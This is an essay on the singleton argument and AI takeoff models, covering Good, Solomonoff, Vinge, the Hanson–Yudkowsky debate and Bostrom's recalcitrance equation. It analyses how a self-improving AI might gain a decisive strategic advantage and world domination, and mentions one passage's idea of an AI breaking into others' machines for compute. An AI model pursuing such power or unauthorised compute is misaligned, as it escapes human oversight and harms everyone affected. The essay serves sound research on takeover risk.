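# Recursive self-improvement and the singleton: what the classic takeoff models predicted and how language models compare

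## The singleton argument and the terms it uses

The singleton argument is that an AI able to improve itself would outpace every rival and become the single highest decision-maker in the world. The statistician I. J. Good published its core in 1965, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom built a fuller model of it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The argument starts from the premise that designing AI is intellectual work. A machine that does such work better than people could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The project that owned the first such machine would soon be so far ahead that nobody could stop it from doing as it liked.

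Put that way it sounds like one claim. It is really five, and each can fail while others hold:

1. AI takes over the work of improving AI.
2. Each improvement makes the next one easier, by enough for progress to keep accelerating.
3. The gains stay within one system or one project.
4. The resulting lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world if it chose to.
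5. The holder uses that advantage, and keeps it.

Steps 1 and 2 concern how fast capability grows, and steps 3 to 5 concern how concentrated it becomes. The classic models joined these two questions, but answering one does not answer the other. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each link in a causal chain by which AI might lead to catastrophe needs its own empirical or theoretical argument, and that support for one link does not automatically extend to the others.

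### Speed: steps 1 and 2

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. The "self" is used loosely. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical essay, applies the term both when people still do almost all the work and when AI does all of it. The term covers a system that edits its own files as well as one that builds an entirely new system, and it applies even if the gains soon taper off.

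Under so broad a definition, recursive self-improvement can be under way long before AI has taken over the work. But the work that people still do limits how fast progress can go. If people must still do a tenth of it at their old pace, and nobody finds a way around that tenth, progress can be at most ten times as fast, however quickly machines do the rest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND report that language models mainly drafted, under human direction. It calls the degree to which AI speeds up AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid capability gains, and proposes that planners revisit the assumptions behind slower forecasts if AI systems automate more than half of AI research.

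Handing AI research over to AI does not by itself make progress accelerate. Better researchers find improvements sooner, but the easy improvements tend to be found first. Suppose the first improvement takes a year and doubles the speed of research. If each further doubling requires one and a half times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third a little under seven. If each requires three times as much work, the second takes eighteen months and the third twenty-seven. AI could be doing all of the research in both cases, but only the first is an intelligence explosion, which is recursive self-improvement strong enough that progress keeps speeding up.

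The model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) is based on this comparison between the strength of the feedback and the rate at which further progress gets harder. The model implies that it is hard to tell from a graph of recent progress whether AI improvement is self-amplifying. A system can enter the self-amplifying regime before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid without self-amplification because research was productive to begin with. Rising difficulty can also end a period of self-amplification.

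*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) represents AI progress as a graph of several feedback loops and shows that net acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by one per cent. Because the elasticities are multiplied, a single low one can make the product small even when the others are high. For example, elasticities of 1.5, 1.5 and 0.2 multiply to 0.45, so a gain of one per cent leads to a further gain of only 0.45 per cent after one pass around the loop.

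Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, and its speed is how quickly that transition happens. An intelligence explosion would shorten the transition, but who ends up with the new capability is a separate question.

### Concentration: steps 3 to 5

In a local takeoff, one project or system gains almost all the new capability while the rest of the world stays behind. This is a much stronger claim than that AI will improve fast. A project that starts small has to improve faster than everyone else combined, including other AI projects with capable machines of their own. If researchers publish their results, change employers or imitate a rival's product, progress can accelerate, as step 2 requires, without the gains staying within one project. In the model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, improvements that organisations share can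 make the whole research ecosystem self-amplifying even when no single organisation is.

Speed can also favour the leader. A rival that copies everything the leader does three months late is only slightly behind while AI progresses slowly. If AI comes to make three years of progress, at the earlier rate, in three months, the same delay leaves the rival the equivalent of three years behind. The gap widens unless the delay shrinks as quickly as progress accelerates. Forethought gives this widening gap as a reason why recursive self-improvement would make a winner-take-all dynamic more likely.

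Even a long lead does not by itself give a project a decisive strategic advantage. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* explains that the advantage depends on its holder's situation, so a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy, since the holder may have to be safe from present and future attack. The lead might also be mostly limited to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" from "broad" capabilities because AI systems could get better at AI research benchmarks without getting better at the wider range of economically valuable tasks.

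Members of an online reading group on Bostrom's book debated how large a lead a project would need in the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). They started from an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One member thought this requirement too strong, because a project might dominate by overpowering a small part of the world economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or by stealing wealth faster than others created it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that even a 10,000-fold gain would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He added that theft works only for someone who is better at it than the rest of the world. He thought it more likely that others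 would confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than that such a firm could steal the world's resources without serious repercussions.

Christiano did think a small project could win if AI research changed abruptly from a small part of what matters in the world to most of it. A company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could then end up with 90 per cent. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without such changes, he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional. On this view, step 4 depends heavily on step 2 and on other people not expecting the change.

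The last step depends on the holder's choices as well as its strength. The usual test case is the American nuclear lead of the 1940s, and people disagree about which step it failed at. Walker's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article that draws heavily on Bostrom's book, argues that human considerations kept the United States from using its advantage to create a singleton, and that a similarly dominant AI might face few such barriers. A member of KatjaGrace's reading group doubted that the advantage was ever decisive. He argued that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. If he was right, the case failed at step 4, and American restraint is little evidence of what the holder of a decisive lead would do.

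### What counts as a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005, published 2006), Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The word comes from set theory, where it means a set with one member. The agency's powers would include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

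Bostrom's examples of possible singletons include a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. A friendly superintelligent machine would be one if nothing else could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. So would a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced to superintelligence, if it achieved world domination. His other examples have no ruler. If all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, he would count those values and everyone who held them as an agency in his broad sense. He also imagines a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough people followed it and could monitor compliance, it would be in the holdouts' interest to join, and a code prescriptive enough to coordinate the whole world would make a singleton.

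This list includes no treaties, but by the reasoning Bostrom applies to the moral code, a binding treaty order could qualify if its institutions had the final say on major questions and could stop any member from breaking away. A treaty that a great power could leave at will would not qualify. A machine that could outthink every living person would not qualify either if it controlled nothing. If its owners or a government can switch it off, it has neither of the two powers. Even a world government would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

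Bostrom also writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic". It could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democratic state does. A superintelligent machine in that role might enforce only a few background conditions and be almost undetectable in daily life. All possible singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems such as arms races, and Bostrom counts this as the main attraction of a good one. The main danger is that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation does too. It would have no neighbours to lose people to, learn from or fall to, as a badly run state has today.

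Bostrom thought Earth-originating intelligent life would more likely than not form a singleton eventually, and AI was only one of his reasons. He pointed to the historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies, and to the chance that people would come to want a singleton, perhaps after a catastrophic war. A decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could also produce one, since the leader could prevent others from catching up. With good enough surveillance and other security technologies, the singleton might be permanent. The five-step argument covers only the AI route, so even if it is wrong, a singleton could still form by consent.

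### What a language model is

Most current discussion of the argument is about large language models. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. It writes by picking a piece, adding it to the text and repeating. Its output depends on its weights, a very large collection of numbers set during training. In pretraining, the developer runs the model on an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to make the words that actually came next more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the kinds of output that scored well more frequent. After training, the weights usually stay fixed. The model can still use new information in its input, and a scaffold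 (the program around the model) can give it tools, memory and instructions, but neither changes the weights. Lasting changes to the model itself require more training. Because the weights are a file, the developer can load them onto many machines and run thousands of copies in parallel, each on its own task or on part of a shared one. Training, running the copies and carrying out experiments all use compute, or processing power.

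### Three senses of "diffuse"

Critics of the singleton argument often reply that AI capability is, or will be, diffuse. "Diffuse" can describe three situations, which weaken different steps of the argument.

Capability can be diffuse across developers, with several companies or states having systems of roughly equal strength. This contradicts the claim that the gains stay within one project (step 3), and without a clear leader, no one has a lead to turn into a decisive strategic advantage (step 4). The claims about speed could still be true, because five rivals could all be going through an intelligence explosion, a few weeks apart.

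Capability can also be diffuse across the technical inputs that produce progress. Better AI comes from chips, electricity, data, training methods, experiments and much else, and perhaps no single input accounts for most of the gain. This would weaken the case for acceleration (step 2), because an AI that becomes superb at inventing training methods may soon be limited by a shortage of chips. It would also weaken the claim that one project keeps the gains (step 3), because a single discovery would no longer put its owner ahead in everything. Open Philanthropy (2016) recorded a view of this kind from the economist Robin Hanson, who thought intelligence was probably fragmented in the way that the world economy is divided into industries. A key insight in one area would then not immediately give an AI an edge across many or all of the others. Still, one rich enough company might buy or build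 every input it needed.

Finally, capability can be diffuse across an agent swarm, meaning many cooperating AI agents, often copies of one model, that work in parallel and exchange messages. A singleton does not have to be one giant mind. If a single project runs all the agents, the swarm does not affect the first four steps, since a project can hold a lead through a hundred thousand copies as well as through one. But step 5 requires the holder to act as a single agency at the highest level, and a swarm whose members work at cross purposes may be unable to. If the agents belong to many different owners, capability is also diffuse across developers or users, and any damage to step 3 comes from that divided ownership.

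## From Good to the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, 1965–2008

The earliest versions of the argument dealt with speed and barely addressed who would end up in charge. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) is mainly about how a network of artificial neurons might store and recall meaning, and the passage that made it famous is only a few sentences long. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) traces the idea in that passage to a 1949 lecture by the mathematician John von Neumann, who described a critical level of complexity above which automata could build automata more capable than themselves. Good had also written in 1959 that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one.

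### Good's premises

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The machine must beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best engineer at engineering, which is a very high bar. But the bar is low in one respect, because the definition compares the machine with one person at a time. Thousands of people work together to design computers, so a machine could outdo each of them individually and still contribute less than all of them combined.

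The next premise is that designing machines is one of these intellectual activities. If so, an ultraintelligent machine would by definition be the better designer. The doubtful part is how much of the work of making a better machine is thinking. Good expected engineers to find the right settings for the first machine, and even the right design philosophy, by successive approximation, using speculation, theory and experiment. Experiments need equipment and take time, however clever the experimenter is. He also expected the machine to be extremely expensive, and estimated that simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost $100 billion, at $10 per artificial neuron. Somebody would have to pay for and build each successor, as well as design it.

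Good concludes from these premises that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. His conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that a better designer will produce a successor that is better by a large enough margin. Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the passage only implies that each machine builds the next. Even if each machine does, the gains may be too small to produce an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 50 per cent better, which designs one that is 25 per cent better, and the gain keeps halving. The improvements never end, but no machine is ever two and a half times as good as the original.

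Good expected large steps mainly because the distance from ordinary to exceptional intelligence seemed short. He thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He had earlier argued this from evolution in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). A baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form, so the hard part might be to build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, but one with the baby Newton's would cost only a small percentage more again. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

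This is a fair reason to doubt that machine ability would stall at the human level. It is much weaker evidence about how hard further improvements become beyond that level, and the explosion depends on that difficulty. Good considered that a brain above a certain size might run into insuperable problems of organisation, as businesses and countries can. But he found other explanations of human limits more acceptable, and thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no such ceiling. His dates were much too early. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century.

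Good does not mention rival projects in the 1965 passage. In the 1962 essay, he hoped there would eventually be a single machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He supposed that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would decide to connect themselves, and he called this a possible route to world government. He added that with tight enough communication between the machines, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several".

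In 1966, a year after Good's paper, a writer named Cade predicted that a nation led by a superior machine would quickly rise to world domination. Other nations would have to hand over their own government to machines or submit, and the process would end in "a single supreme central authority". Muehlhauser reproduces the passage and reads it as an early argument for a singleton. It does not include an intelligence explosion, which Good had described without predicting that power would become concentrated.

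### Solomonoff's vertical asymptote

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of inductive inference, expressed the feedback loop in equations. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) also distinguished machines that match one person from machines that match many. One of his milestones is a machine with roughly a human's problem-solving capacity in fields such as mathematics and science. A later one is a machine with the capacity of the whole community of computer scientists, and the last is a machine with many times that capacity.

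Money and cheaper hardware connect these milestones. Training the first human-level machine would be expensive, but its owners could copy the contents of its memory into the next machine at little cost. Solomonoff estimated that at most several thousand people were responsible for progress in computer science, so ten thousand copies would roughly match them. At the time, the cost of computing was halving about every four years. He assumed that doubling the number of computer scientists by adding artificial ones would cut the halving time to two years. Each dollar would then buy more artificial scientists, who would bring the cost down faster still.

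In his notation, *c* is the size of the community, human and artificial together, and *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. *R* is the yearly spending on artificial scientists, and *A* is a constant, about 0.173, chosen so that a community of size 1 doubles *x* every four years. The model has two equations:

- d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*: the community grows at a rate equal to spending multiplied by what each dollar buys.
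- d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*: the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community.

Together they give d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*. Once *c* is large, the *c*² term makes the growth rate proportional to the square of size, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In ordinary exponential growth, the rate is proportional to size and every doubling takes the same time. When the community has reached ten times its original size, the next doubling takes about seven months, the second three and a half, and the third less than two. Infinitely many doublings fit into about fourteen months from that point, so on a graph the curve approaches a vertical line (a vertical asymptote) at a definite date.

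Spending has surprisingly little effect on the date of the asymptote. If *R* is 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy the equivalent of the whole human community, and the asymptote comes after a little over four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it comes after about eleven years, and with a hundredth, about twenty-one.

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities of this kind usually show where equations stop being valid, and that the assumption most likely to fail was that computing would keep getting cheaper. Vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits had kept the trend going so far, but expecting undiscovered technologies to continue it was only "a faith based on performance of the past". He therefore claimed only that the scientific community could grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years. He guessed that ten thousand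 brain-equivalent machines would cost 100 million dollars by 2025, and the eleven years assume spending of ten million dollars a year from then on. The software also had to be ready, which depended on a general theory of problem solving that he thought might take one to fifty years.

The equations also leave out delay. In them, new ideas immediately make chips cheaper, and cheaper chips immediately become additional scientists. Ord shows that growth cannot reach a vertical asymptote unless the generation time, or the time each turn of the loop takes, shrinks towards zero. If designing a chip and building its factory always took at least a year, Solomonoff's loop could still produce very fast growth, but it would have no asymptote.

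The model doesn't include rivals, since *c* is a single community and all of it benefits from every improvement. In an afterthought, however, Solomonoff argued that two scientists who work separately are about twice as productive as one, but two who communicate very well are far more productive than that. The parts of one large machine would have complete access to each other's contents, so multiplying its capacity by some factor should multiply its scientific output by much more. If that is right, a project that can afford one enormous machine has an advantage over a hundred projects with small ones.

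### From the singularity to seed AI

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the idea without using equations. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, that progress will include creating still more intelligent entities, at ever shorter intervals. Vinge compared this to the arrival of human thought. Animals adapt to many problems only as fast as natural selection allows, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve some problems thousands of times faster. He expected a similar jump from humans to their successors, and used the word "singularity" for the point at which existing models of the future stop being useful. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

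Vinge's singularity does not require a singleton, or even a machine that works alone. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: a computer, a large network together with its users, a very close link between a person and a computer, and biological improvement of the human brain. He thought that the worldwide internet, as a combination of people and machines, might be the first to reach it. His reason for thinking the process unstoppable also assumes several competitors, close enough that another can take over if one stops. He argued that each advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a country which bans it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

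He also described how the prediction could fail. If people could not automate the design of increasingly complex hardware, its performance would level off, and the runaway would never start. The failure would come at the step in Solomonoff's model where AI is supposed to take over the work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, moved the loop from hardware to software. In *Re: seed AI* (1999), a mailing-list message, he claimed to have invented the term "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that understands and can rewrite its own source code. According to the LessWrong wiki entry *Seed AI*, such a program would probably begin with minimal intelligence and reach the human level and beyond over many rounds of rewriting, without human intervention. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky considered what design would make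 such a mind benevolent. Ord cites Yudkowsky's work from that year for the term "recursive self-improvement".

Programs already learned from experience, but the proposed ones would also change their own thinking or code. In another message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky called ordinary learning weak self-improvement and this deliberate self-modification strong self-improvement. In the weak cases he considered, the process doing the improving was powerful from the start and did not become more powerful. He concluded that growth in those cases was a poor guide to strong self-improvement, which might be slower than exponential at first and faster than exponential later.

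This design linked speed to concentration more closely than Good's or Solomonoff's did. Rewriting a program requires no new factory, so each cycle of improvement could be very short. The improvements would also accumulate in one program, on computers that one project controlled, and nobody else would have them unless the project published or sold them or somebody stole them. But early attempts were not encouraging. Solomonoff reported that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver, a pioneering AI program, to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which searched for useful rules of thumb, had succeeded in several problem areas, but Lenat had not got it to devise good rules for itself.

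### The 2008 debate

In November and December 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated these ideas in a long exchange of posts on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. The event they disputed, which they called "foom", was a single AI going from insignificance to overwhelming power before anyone else could react.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected machines to surpass people eventually, and both thought that growth could become far faster than anything in recent history. Hanson based his view on how long the human population or economy took to double in each era, which was roughly 250,000 years among foragers, 1,000 years among farmers and 15 years in the industrial age. Another jump of similar size would give an economy that doubled within weeks or months, and he thought machine intelligence was the most likely cause. He denied that one project would capture the growth,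 so the debate was mostly about whether a takeoff would be local.

#### Yudkowsky's case for a local takeoff

Yudkowsky's best argument was that an AI able to redesign itself would differ from every earlier source of progress. Human knowledge has accumulated for thousands of years, and each discovery has made others easier, but the brain that makes the discoveries has stayed nearly the same. A self-rewriting AI could use its discoveries to improve its own ability to make more. In his post *Hard Takeoff*, he reasoned that when a process's output feeds back into its own power, progress should usually either level off soon or shoot upward. Returns would have to fall within a narrow range for progress to rise at a pace human institutions could comfortably handle, and he expected it to shoot upward over weeks or hours instead.

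Yudkowsky supported this with the evolution of the human brain. Human and chimpanzee brains have similar layouts, and the human brain is only three or four times as large, yet humans have been to the Moon. He took this as a sign that a few changes in architecture can produce an enormous difference in ability. He also noted that natural selection did not seem to take exponentially longer for each further step from early hominids to modern humans, as it should have if improvements to intelligence quickly became harder to find.

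He also compared AI self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. As long as each fission caused, on average, slightly less than one further fission, the reaction died away. One more layer raised the average slightly above one, and the reaction sustained itself and grew. An AI project might likewise look unremarkable until shortly before its self-improvement became self-sustaining. It could then also improve rapidly by getting much more computing power, either by buying it or by breaking into other people's machines.

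#### Hanson's case for a shared takeoff

Hanson replied that tools have always helped people make better tools, and that this has never let one group overtake the rest of the world. He asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which claimed its tools were so good at improving one another that it would soon dominate every industry. A sensible investor would want extraordinary evidence. The nearest real case was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the mouse and early hypertext in the 1960s. Engelbart explicitly planned to use his tools to build better tools. The tools were good and spread throughout the world, but his laboratory did not come to dominate any industry.

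Hanson's deeper argument was that a capable mind depends less on a powerful general architecture than on a great deal of content, meaning facts, skills and special methods that somebody has to acquire piece by piece. Lenat had drawn a similar lesson from Eurisko and then founded Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and Hanson defended Cyc in the debate. If ability rests on content, no single insight or project can produce most of that ability.

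Hanson derived his expectation about rivals from this in a post titled *Shared AI Wins*. He argued that firms that specialise, trade and build on one another's work benefit from improvements across a whole economy, while a secretive project has only its own. Common standards would make it easier for systems to exchange parts and knowledge, and systems that adopted those standards would pull ahead of isolated ones. He cited the Industrial Revolution as a precedent. Britain industrialised first and gained a great deal, but its neighbours copied its methods and it never came to own the world economy.

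He also objected to the size of the claim. In *What Core Argument?* he guessed that an AI that went from unimportant to world-dominating in about a week would have to increase its capability by more than twenty orders of magnitude, doubling roughly every two and a half hours. He knew of nothing in the study of growth or of AI that made such a rate likely.

#### How each answered the other

Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's tools failed to take off because the feedback loop was too weak. A mouse makes an engineer a little more productive but no more intelligent, and an unchanged human brain still does most of the work of inventing the next tool. He applied the same reasoning to Hanson's growth eras, arguing that data from economies run by human brains could not show what would happen when the brain itself became the product. He considered Cyc's hand-written entries a poor substitute for the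 ability to learn, and expected a mind with the right architecture to collect the content it needed by itself. He also doubted that AIs would trade improvements easily, because two systems built on different principles might have no more use for each other's internal parts than two people have for each other's brain tissue.

Hanson answered the comparison with chimpanzees by pointing to culture. He argued that humans pulled ahead because they could pass on what they learned, so each generation started with more than the last. He therefore saw the human takeover as evidence for the importance of accumulated knowledge. He also objected that nobody had tested Yudkowsky's abstractions, such as "recursion" and "optimisation", against a range of cases, whereas economists had checked theirs against long records of innovation. Yudkowsky replied that an unprecedented event may have no suitable record,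 in which case one has to reason about causes as well as one can.

The human example supports a local takeoff less strongly than Yudkowsky needed. Chimpanzees could not copy the human brain, buy access to it or hire away the people who understood it, but an AI company's rivals may be able to do all of these things. Hanson's examples have a weakness too, because Britain's lead lasted for decades while its economy grew by a few per cent a year, which gave its neighbours time to copy. If copying took as long during a much faster takeoff, the leader might be out of reach by the time its rivals had finished copying.

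#### What each side predicted

Neither man offered a formal test, but their positions imply different answers to questions that outsiders can check:

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| How many projects lead? | One project pulls away from all others once its AI can improve itself well enough. | Many firms stay in contention, and leaders gain only modest advantages. |
| How easily do improvements transfer? | With difficulty: they are specific to one system's design, and their owner has reason to keep them secret. | Easily enough for trade, copying and common standards to spread most of the gains. |
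| What accounts for most of the progress? | A few deep insights into architecture, after which the AI finds its own content and resources. | A large stock of content and many small innovations, which take data, money and many contributors. |

The question about insight is the easiest to test early, because anyone can examine what made each new generation of AI better. The number of leading projects is harder to interpret, because Yudkowsky predicted a breakaway only after an AI crossed the threshold of self-sustaining improvement. Several evenly matched companies would therefore refute him only after that point. Early evidence about transfer is also hard to interpret, since methods that spread freely while researchers publish may stop spreading once a company believes they could give it a decisive lead. The development of language models since 2020 provides evidence on all three questions,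 but it does not favour either Hanson or Yudkowsky on all of them.

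## Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's takeoff models, 2013–2014

The 2008 debate left open how quickly improvements to AI become harder to find, and the next two major versions of the argument began from that question. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky tried to make it a problem economists could work on. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave a simple equation for the speed of a takeoff and made a separate argument about how many projects would be ahead when it ended.

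### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky used the term "return on cognitive reinvestment" for what an AI gains by using its thinking to get more hardware, design faster chips or find better algorithms for itself. He quoted the philosopher David Chalmers, who saw the key issue as whether making a system more intelligent leads to an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

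Yudkowsky used Fermi's reactor again to show why the size of the return matters. Fermi's team raised *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced by causing fission, to 1.0006, just above the threshold of one. The neutron level then doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down. It rose this slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the immediate ("prompt") neutrons alone had brought *k* to 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a chain reaction therefore depends on both *k* and the time between generations, which could be very short for an AI that did not have to wait for new chip factories.

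He described three possible outcomes:

- With *k* below one, there is an "intelligence fizzle". Each further gain costs exponentially more computing power, so millions of copies of a genius accomplish only slightly more than one.
- With *k* slightly above one, there is an "intelligence combustion". AIs gradually take over more of the world's intellectual work and economic growth speeds up, but no single AI contributes more than a tiny fraction of the progress. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
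- With prompt *k* well above one, there is an intelligence explosion. The first AI with sustainable returns improves itself greatly before it needs any new factories.

Yudkowsky took his evidence about AI from historical records of growth, not from the reactor analogy. The records support different conclusions. Exponentially more computing power had produced only steady gains in the ratings of chess programs. Yet Deep Rybka 3, a later program running on an ordinary processor, was rated about 500 points higher than IBM's Deep Blue while performing a fifth as many calculations per second. Yudkowsky concluded that no single law of growth covered all the cases, and that a useful model would have to separate the researchers' effort and ability from the difficulty of the problem.

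He illustrated such a model with Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. If human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months, researchers who themselves run on those computers should need nine months for the next doubling, then four and a half, and computing speed would reach infinity after 36 months. He did not trust these numbers. But he argued that anyone who claims improvements get harder quickly enough to prevent an explosion must also explain how human engineers made exponential progress against the same rising difficulty. This demand is fair, although growing budgets helped the engineers. Faster thought might also be of limited use. The writer Kevin Kelly, whose objection appears in *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for KatjaGrace's reading group, expected that progress would still depend on slower processes that thinking cannot speed up.

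### The inference from human evolution

In 2008, Yudkowsky argued from the small physical difference between human and chimpanzee brains. His 2013 argument is more careful. In a post introducing the report, he wrote that the growth of hominid brains is evidence of increasing returns in evolutionary fitness, presumably because the wiring was improving. He did not treat it as a direct measure of how intelligence increases with brain size. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection should enlarge the brain only while the extra tissue leads to more surviving offspring despite the energy it uses. Since hominid brains kept growing, the benefit of a larger brain must have continued to outweigh its energy demands.

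He again combined this with the timing, pointing out that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. As in 2008, he expected an AI to grow much faster than human knowledge had, because it could redesign itself.

The inference has several weak points. If a better brain helped mainly in outwitting other hominids, each improvement may have increased fitness because the neighbours were becoming cleverer too, even if the returns to solving technical problems were falling. Elapsed time is also a rough measure of how much selection took place. Yudkowsky himself raised the possibility that *Homo erectus* seems a natural milestone only because it is distant enough to have its own species name. The evidence may also reflect a selection effect, because only a lineage that became intelligent can look back at its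 own history, and its path may have been unusually easy.

Even with a correct account of evolution, engineers could not infer how hard their own task is. Yudkowsky calculated that a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage would take about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, whereas a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of working parts in a day. Engineers therefore search much faster than natural selection, but the improvements they need may be further apart than those evolution found, particularly beyond the human level, where the evolutionary record stops. At most, the record is evidence against a steep rise in difficulty below that level.

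### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom measured the takeoff between two fixed points, from when a machine matches an ordinary adult of 2014 to when it vastly exceeds the combined ability of humanity. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, long enough for governments to test policies and negotiate treaties. A moderate one lasts months or years, so people would have to rely mostly on existing institutions. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, and its outcome depends on what people prepared beforehand.

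In chapter 4, he modelled the speed as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed for each further unit of improvement. Doubling optimization power therefore doubles the speed of progress if recalcitrance stays the same, but leaves it unchanged if recalcitrance also doubles.

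The effort comes from the system itself, the staff of its project, and whatever the project can use from the rest of the world's work. The crossover is the point after which the system contributes more than the other two combined. Bostrom expected effort to grow before the crossover because a promising machine attracts money and researchers. After the crossover, every gain in the system's ability adds to the effort that produces the next gain.

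*Superintelligence 6* illustrates how far an ordinary company is from crossover. If Google made its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its employees spent about 0.5 per cent of their working time searching, they would save 0.05 per cent of their working time. The improvement would feed back into Google's work, but almost all of what drove its progress would still come from outside the company. The notes also give reason to doubt how much additional attention helps before crossover. Government funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980, but the measures of technical progress in the notes show surprisingly little response.

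Bostrom's case for low recalcitrance around the human level rests on several possibilities. One missing insight might hold up a project that had everything else ready. A general reasoning component might improve unnoticed while an older, specialised component still gave better answers, and then suddenly overtake it. A machine that read with a ten-year-old's understanding, but at machine speed, could absorb the Library of Congress within weeks. There might also be a hardware overhang, with enough computing power already available to run vast numbers of copies as soon as the software was ready.

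A participant in the reading group objected that developers would probably have used the text and hardware already, since a human-level machine that read extremely fast would presumably have read most of the internet while learning to read. Bostrom partly anticipated the hardware objection. A million dollars could buy thousands of times as much computing power for a program that ran on one personal computer, but expanding a program that already needed a supercomputer would cost far more. He did not rule out a slow takeoff, but he concluded that a fast or moderate one looked more likely.

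### Constant, falling and rising recalcitrance

Suppose that after crossover the system supplies all the optimization power, in an amount equal to its intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance is a constant *k* (unrelated to the *k* of the reactor), the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k*. Intelligence then grows exponentially, as *I* = *I*₀e^(*t*/*k*), where *I*₀ is the starting level. Each doubling takes about 0.69*k*. If *k* is ten months, intelligence doubles roughly every seven months and takes almost six years to grow a thousandfold. Bostrom thought that doublings might take seconds in some scenarios, but the speed depends entirely on *k*, which the equation does not determine.

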